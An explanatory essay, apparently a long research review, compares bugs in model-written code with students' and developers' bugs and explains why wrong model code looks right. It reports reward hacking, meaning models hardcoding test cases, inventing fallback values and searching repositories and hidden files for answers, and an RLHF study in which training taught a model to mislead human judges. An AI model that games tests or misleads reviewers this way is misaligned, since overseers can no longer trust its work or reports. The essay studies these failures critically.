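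A few of the bugs were strange. GPT-4 once wrote `if () { return true; }`, with no condition, and MacNeil and colleagues found it hard to see why a student would do that. GPT-4 also rarely made the most typical student mistakes. Mismatched brackets made up 4.8% of its answers, and wrong arguments never appeared. When the researchers gave it the list of 18 mistakes and their frequencies, its mix of mistakes no longer differed significantly from the students'.

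Their second experiment is a fairer comparison, because it used the same four exercises as an earlier study of 900 students and covered only off-by-one errors. An array of length *n* has positions 0 to *n* − 1, and a loop over it can be off by one at either end. The table compares the students' results with GPT-4's under three different instructions.

| Error | Students | GPT-4, no guidance | GPT-4, given the four kinds | GPT-4, given kinds and frequencies |
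|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end | 64.6% | 20% | 21% | 30% |
| Misses the first item | 20.9% | 13% | 21% | 21% |
| Misses the last item | 7.5% | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| Reads before the start | 6.9% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Combination, other bug or no bug | 0% | 48% | 17% | 9% |

Nearly two-thirds of the students' errors ran past the end of the array, as one would expect from people who are used to counting from 1 and so treat position *n* as the last item. When GPT-4 was given the four kinds of error without their frequencies, it spread its bugs almost evenly among them. Even with the frequencies, it wrote fewer than half as many of the most common error as the students had. GPT-4 could produce each kind of error, but not in the proportions that a shared misunderstanding would cause.

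Newer models imitate students better, at least to a human reader. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, used 37 exercises from an introductory course and about 74,000 different student programs that compiled but were wrong. They asked five models for programs that a student might have written, each with exactly one logic error. Two people then reviewed 205 student programs and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing which were which, and took 164 of the model's programs (83.7%) for student work.

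The result is too weak to support Keramati and colleagues' conclusion that the synthetic errors are functionally indistinguishable from real ones. Both judges helped write the study, and the results don't include how often they took the real programs for student work. Judges who answered "student" nearly every time would also have produced a figure like 83.7%.

The judges even rated the synthetic programs as more typical of students than the real ones, by 4.27 to 3.78 on a five-point scale. Faulty conditions and boundary errors made up 68% of the synthetic errors but only 37% of the real ones. Of the real programs, 28% fitted none of the named categories, often because they had several faults or took the wrong approach. Some of this difference comes from the instruction to include exactly one error in each synthetic program, a limit that real students did not have.

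The resemblance also weakened on harder exercises, meaning those with the most student submissions. Keramati and colleagues measured this by finding the most similar student program for each synthetic one and counting the changes needed to turn the structure of one into that of the other. The count was lowest overall for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 at their best, and much higher for GPT-5. Harder exercises may simply need longer programs, which leave more to change, and the researchers did not adjust for length. The measure also counts differences in style that are unrelated to the error.

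Yeltekin also asked the 13 models to answer the same 60 questions the way someone with a particular misconception would. Claude Opus 5 chose the matching wrong answer 96.7% of the time. Qwen3-coder, an open model specialised in programming, did so only 45% of the time and mostly gave the correct answer instead, while a general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size scored 86.7%. Opus 5 had answered every question correctly when it could answer normally, so its score on this test is not evidence of the errors it makes in its own work.

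### Planted bugs and natural bugs

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) collected natural errors from models in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. To test systems that fix bugs, they needed faulty solutions to the same Python tasks from different sources. They asked two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the stronger gpt-oss-20b, to solve each task normally, and kept the solutions that ran but failed at least one test.

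The human bugs in the benchmark were introduced deliberately. Two annotators took a correct solution to each task and broke it with one to four small changes, following instructions to imitate realistic developer mistakes. The researchers don't give the annotators' professional background when describing how they built the benchmark, so there is no reason to treat the bugs as typical of junior developers. In a further set, annotators edited faulty drafts by GPT-5-mini.

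| Source of the bug | Tests failed, on average | Bugs that failed every test | Bugs that GPT-5.2 fixed after seeing the test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in correct code | 66.2% | 31.5% | 67.7% |
| People, in GPT-5-mini's faulty drafts | 54.2% | 17.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.5% | 29.1% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5% | 20.5% | 50.4% |

The bugs of gpt-oss-20b caused fewer test failures than the planted human bugs, so a single test was less likely to expose them. For the weaker Qwen model, there was almost no difference. This is consistent with better models making errors that are harder to detect, but two models are too few to establish it. Choi and colleagues discarded programs that failed because of undefined names or missing imports, which removed some of the models' most visible mistakes.

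One of their tasks shows how planted and natural bugs can differ. It asks for a statistical analysis of "the sum of rows" of a table. That can mean a separate total for each row, or all the rows added together. For a table with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4:

```python
arr.sum(axis=1)   # one total per row: 3 and 7
arr.sum(axis=0)   # one total per column: 4 and 6
```

The correct solution uses row totals, but both models calculated column totals. The annotator, who was planting a bug in the correct solution, instead changed a setting in the analysis from 1 to 10. Someone who starts with a correct solution has little opportunity to misread the task, so planted bugs probably include too few that come from misunderstanding it.

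This would also help explain why the models' bugs were harder to fix. Reversing a small change restores a correct program, but correcting a misreading can mean solving the task again. Without the test results, GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of the planted bugs but only 17.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b.

Choi and colleagues used a model to compare how each faulty program differed from the correct one, and found that the most similar differences tended to come from the same source. But a misconception produces a different kind of cluster. A planted bug differs from the correct solution in a few places, while a model's own solution can differ from it throughout, so the method may have grouped the programs by how they were produced rather than by what was wrong with them.

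### When researchers count the errors

Much of the apparent contrast between beginners' syntax errors in the BlueJ data and the subtle errors in studies of coding agents depends on when the researchers counted the errors.

Altadmri and Brown checked students' code at every compilation, so their data include a bracket that was missing for 17 seconds. Cuadron and Gupta judged an agent's code only after the agent had submitted it, nearly always after running tests. They would not have counted a bracket that the agent left out and soon put back.

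Suppose a student and an agent make the same ten mistakes in an exercise. Eight of the mistakes stop the program, and both fix those eight before they submit. A study that counts the student's mistakes at every compilation but the agent's only at submission would record ten for the student, most of them obvious, and two for the agent, both silent.

When models can't run their code, their errors look much more like those in the BlueJ data. Nogueira and colleagues collected tens of thousands of programs that did not compile, written by models without tools.

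Students' errors look more like those of agents when researchers count them at submission. An analysis on sanand0's website covers 38,683 final submissions to a national programming assessment. About four in ten failed, and the same five mistakes recurred across different questions and terms. The analysis opens with a student whose program passes all three sample tests and then scores zero.

The real student programs in Keramati and colleagues' study also all compiled. Their largest named groups of errors were faulty conditions (24.9%), misunderstandings of the problem or the method (14.6%) and boundary errors (12.2%). Codex's two largest groups in Tambon and colleagues' study, missed corner cases and misinterpretations, were similar. The categories don't match exactly, and Codex is an old model, but judging by these studies, the errors of beginners and models are much more alike than they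 appear from the compilation data.

### Evidence on employed juniors

Students in a first programming course are a poor substitute for junior developers. They write short programs from scratch, usually for carefully worded exercises. Junior developers more often change large programs that other people wrote, in response to vague requests that they can ask colleagues to clarify. Cuadron and Gupta's agents most often failed by breaking behaviour unrelated to the request, a mistake that students can hardly make when an exercise starts with an empty file.

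The evidence on employed juniors from Karpathy, Sakkinen and the people who replied to Sakkinen consists of recollections of colleagues. These are useful as descriptions, but they come from different workplaces and give no rates. They may also have the same problem as the error counts, because a senior developer mostly sees a junior's code after the junior has tested it and perhaps asked someone about it, but may watch an agent's failed attempts as they happen. Studies of working developers' code can show how many errors people make in real projects, but they are only useful for judging juniors if they record each developer's experience.

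A direct test would give juniors and agents the same requests in the same codebase and let both run the code and ask questions. Researchers would record errors each time the code runs and at submission. They would also need to record what each participant reported about the work, because the finished code alone isn't enough to test Sakkinen's complaint about masked bugs. If a junior and an agent leave the same workaround in the same file but only the junior mentions it, the agent's workaround is more likely to surprise its team later.

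## Is model-written code more defective than human code in real projects?

A model can make stranger errors than a person without making more of them. Researchers have compared the number of errors in real projects, mostly by counting static-analysis warnings or by tracing bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. The human code comes from open-source contributors of varying experience, and none of the studies below separates out junior developers, so the results apply to programmers in general.

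### Warnings in committed code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for comments in which developers credited a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They identified the function or file each comment described and matched it with human code from the same project, in the same language and usually of similar length. To keep unmarked AI code out of the human group, they used only code from before the project's first known use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other parts of files, and for 7,471 whole files.

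CodeQL, a static analysis tool, produced 10.04 warnings per thousand lines of AI-generated code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. High-risk warnings were about equally common overall (0.514 and 0.52), but AI-generated code had more of them in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and human code had more in C++, Java and Python.

Much of the overall gap comes from the two most common categories of warning: values that a program stores but never uses, and code that can never run. Together they made up 51.0% of the warnings in human code and 44.6% in AI-generated code. Without them, the rates would be about 6.6 for human code and 5.6 for AI-generated code. Both can be signs of a mistake, but they seldom make a program give a wrong answer.

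The other warnings differed somewhat between AI-generated and human code. AI-generated code had a larger share of warnings about exception handling, including code that detects an error and then ignores it. DAPLab's journal application had a similar problem. Human code had a larger share of what Mao and colleagues call concurrency and resource warnings, such as failing to release a file or connection after use. The concurrency label is doubtful, because the category behind it (CWE-208) officially covers timing differences that can reveal secrets.

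### Why warnings are not bugs

A static analyser checks code against general rules rather than the specification, so it would find nothing wrong with the shop's discount code. It also often warns about code that does what its author intended.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) show how much this can affect a count in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects and had three models write each one again from its first line and description. The models, mostly old ones, were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20b for C). Nobody edited or tested the results before the analysers ran on them.

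In Python, the human functions had 429,247 warnings and the OpenAI model's had 185,110. But 202,259 of the human warnings were about one habit, which looks like this:

```python
def show_balance(account):
    print(account._balance)
```

The underscore marks `_balance` as intended for internal use, and the analyser warns about code that reads it from outside. The function still works, and Improta and colleagues note that open-source developers often do this on purpose. Some of these warnings may arise only because each function was analysed on its own, outside the class where such access is normal.

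The models' functions were also about half as long as the human ones, so the result depends on whether one counts warnings per function or per line. The per-line figures below are estimates based on the total number of warnings and the average function length.

| Language | Human, per function | OpenAI model, per function | Human, per 1,000 lines | OpenAI model, per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
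| Python | 1.50 | 0.65 | 118 | 95 |
| Java | 0.91 | 0.73 | 65 | 81 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.68 | 30 | 47 |

The OpenAI models had fewer warnings per function than people in all three languages, but more per line in Java and C. Without the underscore rule, they would also have had more per line in Python (about 92 to 62). The choice of model matters just as much. Qwen had the most warnings of any group in Python and the fewest in Java.

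The kinds of warning differed more consistently. In Python and C, all three models left parameters unused more often than people did. In C, unused parameters made up 7.8% of the warnings for human code and between 11.8% and 31.5% for the models' code. In Java, the most common warning for human code was about functions with too many branches. The set-up probably explains some of these differences. A model that sees only a function's first line and description may not be able to tell what a parameter is for, and longer functions naturally have more branches.

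Improta and colleagues also scanned the functions for security weaknesses. In Java, the scanner flagged 3.0% of the human functions and between 6.1% and 19.6% of the models'. But in C, human code had the most high-severity warnings, mainly for buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The models' code had fewer buffer overflow warnings but more for race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

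A small test of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave different results. Improta and colleagues chose 600 tasks on which the older models had produced many warnings. Claude wrote functions nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and somewhat shorter ones in C. Its code had 933 ordinary warnings overall, compared with 947 for the human code. But it had security warnings on 30.2% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for the human code, and the gap was clearest in Python.

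### How to trace a bug to its origin

A bug fix is better evidence than a warning, because someone noticed that the program was wrong. Researchers commonly trace fixes with a method called SZZ, after the initials of its inventors. It searches a project's history for changes whose descriptions contain words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash". For each fix, it finds the earlier change that last edited the lines the fix removed or replaced, and marks that change as the cause of the bug.

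Here is an invented fix, with a minus sign before the old line and a plus sign before the new one:

```diff
 def average(prices):
-    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
+    return sum(prices) / max(len(prices), 1)
```

The old line crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. SZZ attributes the bug to the last change to that line. If a person wrote `sum(p) / len(p)` and an agent later renamed `p` to `prices`, SZZ attributes the person's bug to the agent.

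A developer could also fix the crash this way:

```diff
 def average(prices):
+    if not prices:
+        return 0
     return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

This fix removes nothing, so the basic method has no old line to look up and finds no cause. *AgentSZZ* (2026), which uses a language model to do the tracing, cites earlier work on both problems, covering the effect of refactoring and "ghost commits", which are changes that the method cannot link. Fixes that only add code are a particular problem when judging models, because missed corner cases and unfinished work are among models' most common errors and are often fixed by adding the missing code.

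The first step, identifying bug fixes, also produces errors. A change described as "fix typo in manual" counts as a bug fix, while a real fix described as "handle empty lists" doesn't. SZZ also can't count a bug that nobody has fixed yet, so it misses latent defects and silent failures that users haven't noticed. If a model's errors take longer to find than a person's, a count made too early will favour the model.

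### Bugs traced to merged pull requests

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, from the same popular Python projects and the same periods, up to November 2025. They divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal quarters, and calculated the share of agent and human pull requests that contained at least one change SZZ identified as the source of a bug.

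The agents' share was lower in every quarter, but the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth (*p* = 0.021). If agents and people did not really differ, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time. That is weak evidence after four separate tests, for which a common correction would require a *p*-value below 0.0125. The gap was also small, with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.068, which for two groups of equal size means a difference of at most 6.8 percentage points.

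Mazloomzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their tracing tool makes many mistakes. In an earlier evaluation by other researchers, only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused a bug, and it caught 67% of all the changes that had. At those rates, for every 100 changes that cause bugs, it catches 67 and wrongly flags about 105 others. If such mistakes affect agents and people equally, they make any real difference harder to detect. The study gives no sign that merged agent pull requests cause more bugs, but it can't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

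### Who wrote the code, and who checked it

All of these pull requests had passed review. Project maintainers merged about 85% of the human pull requests, while the estimated rate for agents ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude Code. If reviewers rejected more of the agents' faulty work than of the humans', the merged sample makes agents look less error-prone than they are. The sample is reasonable for judging what agents add to a project, but not how often they make mistakes.

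The agents may also have had easier work. Their most frequent tasks were documentation, dependency management and testing, and a change to documentation rarely breaks a program. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did not match the human pull requests by task. The study by Mao and colleagues has a similar problem, because its AI-generated code is what developers chose to keep, perhaps after several rounds of corrections. Developers may also have avoided AI when mistakes would have been serious. Commits (recorded changes) that involved AI came within 30 days before a release 62.2% of the time, compared with 69.4% for human commits.

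Finally, AI may have written some of the code that studies count as human. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for traces of agents in more than 180 million repositories. In one snapshot they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but a search for its account name would have found only 3.3% of them. Cursor left no trace in the commits they searched, even though 28,909 projects contained its configuration file. The mix of agents researchers find also depends on the kind of trace they look for, since Codex appears mostly in pull requests and Claude Code mostly in direct commits.

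Unmarked agent code gets counted as human code, which makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 10% of human pull requests and 14% of agent pull requests cause bugs. If agents wrote a quarter of the pull requests labeled as human, that group would show a rate of 11%, and the gap would shrink from four points to three. Mao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using older human code, but they then compare code from different periods in a project's life.

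That difference in period also affects their strongest evidence against AI-generated code, which is that it received more follow-up changes than human code over 90 days, and slightly more fixes, although there was little difference in the first week. But they took the human code from periods when the project was no longer growing or shrinking quickly, when any code is likely to change less. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also cite Popescu and colleagues' study of about 110,000 pull requests, in which agents' code was less likely than human code to survive and more likely to need later changes. However, people can rewrite code for reasons other than bugs.

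### Is agent code harder to build on?

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by giving people and agents the same task. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took real changes from four coding benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions involved. An agent had to write them again and pass the existing tests. The same model then attempted the benchmark's original task twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the human developers' version. They ran hidden tests on both results.

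The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, they solved fewer tasks when they started from agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro (from 45.2% to 32.0%). Claude did 6.2 points better with agent code on one benchmark, but that comparison had only 16 tasks, so the difference is one task. Across all runs, the two starting points led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and human code was the better start in 64.3% of them. If the starting point made no difference, that figure should be about 50%.

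Common measures of complexity and length in the starting code did not explain the result. Changes to input checks and error handling did help to explain it. Here is a simplified example of the kind of change Patel and colleagues describe:

```python
# human version: a missing setting raises an error
return config.timeout

# agent version: a missing setting returns None
return getattr(config, "timeout", None)
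```

Both versions return the same value when the setting exists, and both pass the tests if none of them tries a missing setting. The odds that only the human starting point led to success were 1.83 times as high when the agent's version contained a change of this sort. But a model that examined the failures linked only about a fifth of them directly to such a change, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

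The experiment gives the human code an advantage because its developers also wrote the tests for the next task, and those tests may depend on details of the original code that nobody described to the agent. But other parts of a real project can depend on such details too. The result applies only to agents continuing the work, since no people took part in the second step.

### More errors or different errors?

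These studies don't establish whether model-written code in real projects has more or fewer errors than human code. Which of the two gets more warnings depends on the language, the model and the unit of measurement, and the traced bugs show at most a small advantage for agents after review. Patel and colleagues' result is the clearest evidence against agents, but it measures how well the next change goes, and code without bugs can still be a poor base for that change. None of the four comparisons counts production incidents, the failures that matter most to users.

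The evidence is better for a difference in the kind of defect, especially in how code deals with errors. Mao and colleagues found this difference in warnings, Patel and colleagues in failed follow-up tasks, and DAPLab in applications that it built and used. But in Improta and colleagues' Python functions, human code had more warnings about failing to check for unusual conditions (13,157) than code from ChatGPT (1,539) or Qwen (8,214). The models in that study were older and worked without a project around them, so the result is weaker evidence about current agents, but it is a reason not to treat poor error handling as a reliable sign that a model wrote the code.

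## Why does the wrong code look right?

Many of the errors in models' code are hard to see, and four mechanisms could explain why. A model first learns to imitate code that people wrote. Its developers may then train it to win people's approval and to pass tests. Finally, compilers, tests and reviewers remove the obvious errors from its code, so most of the remaining ones are subtle. These mechanisms can work together, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

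### Imitation

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. For each sequence of tokens in the training data, the training process adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

```text
loss = −log p(t₁) − log p(t₂ | t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)
```

Here p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token given the first. The loss is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens that came next. The loss doesn't depend on whether the code works, so if the programmer wrote a bug, a model that predicted the bug gets a lower loss than one that predicted the correct code.

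Suppose that 70% of programmers write the right token at a certain point and 30% write the same wrong one. A model that gives the right token a probability of *q* and the wrong one 1 − *q* has an average loss of −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*). This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61. Raising *q* to 0.9 would make the model write the right token more often, but would increase the loss to 0.76. Training therefore favours a model that writes the bug about as often as people do.

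It also helps to explain why the wrong code reads well. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, describe a Java program that needed to read through two objects, `p1` and `p2`. In simplified form, its developers had written:

```java
iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);   // should be p2
```

The program reads the first object twice and never reads the second. The developers later fixed this bug, but GPT-3.5 reproduced it when Guo and colleagues gave it the code that came before. Only one character in the second line is wrong. The names, layout and method call match the correct version, and they are also the easiest parts to predict.

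Guo and colleagues tested seven models on 546 old bugs in Java projects. They gave each model everything before the faulty line and compared the next line it wrote with both the buggy and the fixed version. On average, each model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. DeepSeek-R1, a newer model that works through a problem before answering, did little better, with 192 lines closer to the fix and 178 closer to the bug. The researchers compared only the text and did not run the completed programs. They also tested only places where a person had already made a mistake.

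The models may have memorised some of the bugs. On average, 44% of their buggy lines were identical to the original bug, and for GPT-4o it was 83%. On a second collection of more recent bugs, which were less likely to be in its training data, only 117 of GPT-4o's 567 buggy lines (21%) were identical. But it still wrote buggy lines about as often as correct ones (567 to 542), so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

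In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used small open models trained largely on a public collection of code, so they could check what the models had been trained on. For 67% of the single-line bugs they studied, that collection contained neither the bug nor its fix. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fixed one, and the difference was larger when the bug had been in the training data. Yet some measures of the probabilities the models assigned favoured the fix, including the probability of the least likely token in each version. A model can therefore contain some information about which version is right and still write the wrong one.

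### Bugs in the code nearby

A model also imitates the code in front of it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI reported this about Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 short Python exercises. One exercise asks for the planets between two given planets. The wrong solution works for Jupiter and Neptune, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus, because it assumes that the first planet is the one nearer the Sun.

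Chen and colleagues then gave Codex 158 exercises, each preceded by three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples had subtle bugs than when they were correct. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. The gap also grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, and attributes the growing gap to the training data, in which buggy code is likely to be followed by more buggy code. A model that predicts better can also pick up this pattern better.

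Codex is long obsolete, and developers now train models in many ways that it never went through. But Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found a similar effect in current agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They blanked out a piece of code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw in real C and C++ projects and asked an agent to write it again from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was either secure or insecure. The difference could be as small as one line, as in this invented example:

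```c
if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;   // missing in the insecure version
memcpy(buf, data, len);
```

The first line makes sure that the data fits into a fixed space in memory, and the second copies it there. For the same task, the share of secure answers was on average 35.4% lower when the similar code was insecure. Sun and colleagues used only 20 pairs of tasks. All of them were at places where the project contained something to copy, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary work. In a second experiment, three agents wrote new web applications in a folder next to unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was only 3.4% lower on average than when there were no existing applications. Secure existing applications made the new code more secure.

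The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Explanations given after the fact are weak evidence of what caused a choice, but these agree with the experiment. As with Codex, a warning in the instructions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Telling the agents to follow the existing style made it stronger.

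Not every test has found this. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, showed models short functions that were either insecure or patched, and concluded that the models did not learn vulnerabilities from them. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues' C and C++ agents were completing code that closely resembled the existing code. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) reports a result closer to theirs. Four models adapting existing code to a new setting often overlooked bugs that the new setting created, and repeated them.

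Imitation is the best supported of the four mechanisms, because it follows from how models are first trained and appears in controlled experiments on both old and current models. A new bug may therefore look right to a reviewer partly because it matches the rest of the project.

### Training on approval

After the first stage, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. If raters approve wrong code, training rewards it just as it rewards correct code. Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that a capable model trained on user approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful.

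Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, and difficult programming problems with about 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they based a substitute on a pilot study, in which people judging programs had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. They rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, defined as the two that its programs had passed most often before this training. The substitute's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

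Ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on inputs of their choice, and did not know which version of the model had written it. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
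| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the share of correct programs barely changed. False approvals rose by 18.3 points. Nine of the ten students made more errors than before, even though as a group they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

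After the training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a student wrote, but now they could pass all three to five of a student's tests. One program passed four of a student's tests, which left the student certain that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The students also tended to look first for lines that might read past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote fewer of these.

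The programming model was trained without human ratings, so the experiment examines the effect of using a weak test in place of human approval. The model was trained to pass simple tests and wrote programs that did, and the students also used simple tests to check them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only programs that passed every test, correctness rose and false approvals increased far less. This suggests that the cause was the weak reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

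Later work has cast doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that, in the programming half, the training had cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. This limit may encourage dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. They did not rerun the programming half, but when they reran one of the question-answering experiments with the flaws corrected, the misleading behaviour disappeared.

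In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues add that they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws accounted for most of the effect in programming. The original researchers reply on the same page that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and they stand by their conclusion. The critics accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but ten students and a 7-billion-parameter model are not enough to estimate how much it affects the code that today's much larger models write.

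### Training on tests

Unlike most other text, code can be checked by a computer, and developers of current coding models make heavy use of this. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that they train frontier models on tasks built from real software projects and count a passing set of tests as success. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model to increase the average reward. A program that passes because of a gap in the tests gets the same reward as a correct one.

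An invented example shows what might fit through such a gap. An online shop has a table of postage rates, and Norway is missing from it. A test expects a 3-kilogram parcel to Norway to cost 12 euros. The right solution is to find the Norwegian rates and add them. Either of these would also pass:

```python
# special case: correct for the parcel in the test
if country == "Norway" and weight == 3:
    return 12

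# fallback value: every missing country now costs 12
return rates.get(country, 12)
```

Most reviewers would notice the first one. The second looks like sensible defensive programming, and it stops the program from crashing when a country is missing. Removing a check can also look right. If a test fails because the program rejects a parcel with no address, deleting the check makes the test pass, but the shop can then accept parcels it cannot deliver.

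During training, a model nearly always loses its reward if its code crashes, but it loses the reward for a made-up value only if a test checks that value. This would fit the suppressed errors that DAPLab saw in agents' applications and the changes to error handling that Patel and colleagues connected with failures on later tasks. The link is a guess, because neither group studied how the models had been trained.

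Training on tests should also be more likely to teach shortcuts when the problems are hard. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy problem, and 70 are correct while 4 pass by a shortcut. Only about one in twenty of the rewarded attempts is then a shortcut. In 100 attempts at a hard problem, perhaps 1 is correct and 4 pass by a shortcut, so four-fifths of the rewards go to shortcuts.

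Gui's results fit this pattern. The test used problems the models had not seen, in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. They searched the project's history for the developers' fix, looked directly in the database where the version-control system stores old files, and searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui concludes that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer.

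This is good evidence that models trained on tests look for other ways to pass them, but less direct evidence about plausible-but-wrong code, because a model that finds the developers' own fix will submit correct code. The shortcuts that leave bugs behind are special cases, fallback values and removed checks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) lists code written around the test cases as a known form of reward hacking, and notes that test-based rewards are vulnerable to it unless carefully designed.

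These shortcuts are hard to measure because an ordinary mistake can have the same result. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which trains models in a setting built to study reward hacking, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't enough to show reward hacking. A model that overlooks the empty list will get the same results. *Countdown-Code* therefore has a monitor examine each solution together with both sets of tests, and reports the confirmed cases as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. By that standard, the patches that failed Yu and colleagues' stronger tests are wrong but not necessarily the result of reward hacking.

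The best-known example of an invented value comes from an informal test by Jamie Twiss, described in an IEEE Spectrum guest article, *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026). Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a short program that failed because it used a column missing from a table of data, roughly like this:

```python
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1
```

No change to the code can supply the missing data. The older versions tended to point out that the column was missing or to add a check for it. GPT-5 replaced the column with each row's position in the table:

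```python
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

This code runs and fills the new column with believable numbers that have nothing to do with the missing data. Twiss takes it as a sign that coding assistants are moving from obvious failures to silent ones. The test was small and used only one impossible request, and models have changed a lot since then. The test also can't show which kind of training was responsible, because a user who runs the code once and sees no error may approve of it too.

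Wrong code can look right without any intent to deceive. GenProg, an early program repair tool that contained no language model, passed weak tests by deleting features. Training a language model on weak tests can have the same result, but unlike GenProg, the model will then repeat the shortcut on new tasks.

### Filtering

Even without any of this training, the errors that people meet in finished code would be harder to see than the errors a model makes on its first attempt. Compilers, tests and reviewers are better at catching obvious errors than subtle ones. Suppose a model writes 30 wrong programs (the numbers are again invented), of which 20 are obviously wrong and 10 subtly wrong:

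| | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | Total | Subtle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 20 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Removed by checks | 18 | 2 | 20 | |
| Remaining | 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% |

The checks have removed two-thirds of the wrong programs, including two of the subtle ones, so the code now has fewer errors of both kinds. But four out of five of the remaining errors are subtle, and someone who sees only the remaining programs may conclude that the model is good at hiding its errors.

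The size of the shift depends on what fraction of each type of error gets through the checks. The example starts with one subtle error for every two obvious ones. The checks miss 80% of the subtle errors and 10% of the obvious ones, which leaves four subtle errors for every obvious one, eight times the original ratio. The subtle share rises whenever checks miss a larger fraction of subtle errors than of obvious ones, which they do almost by definition.

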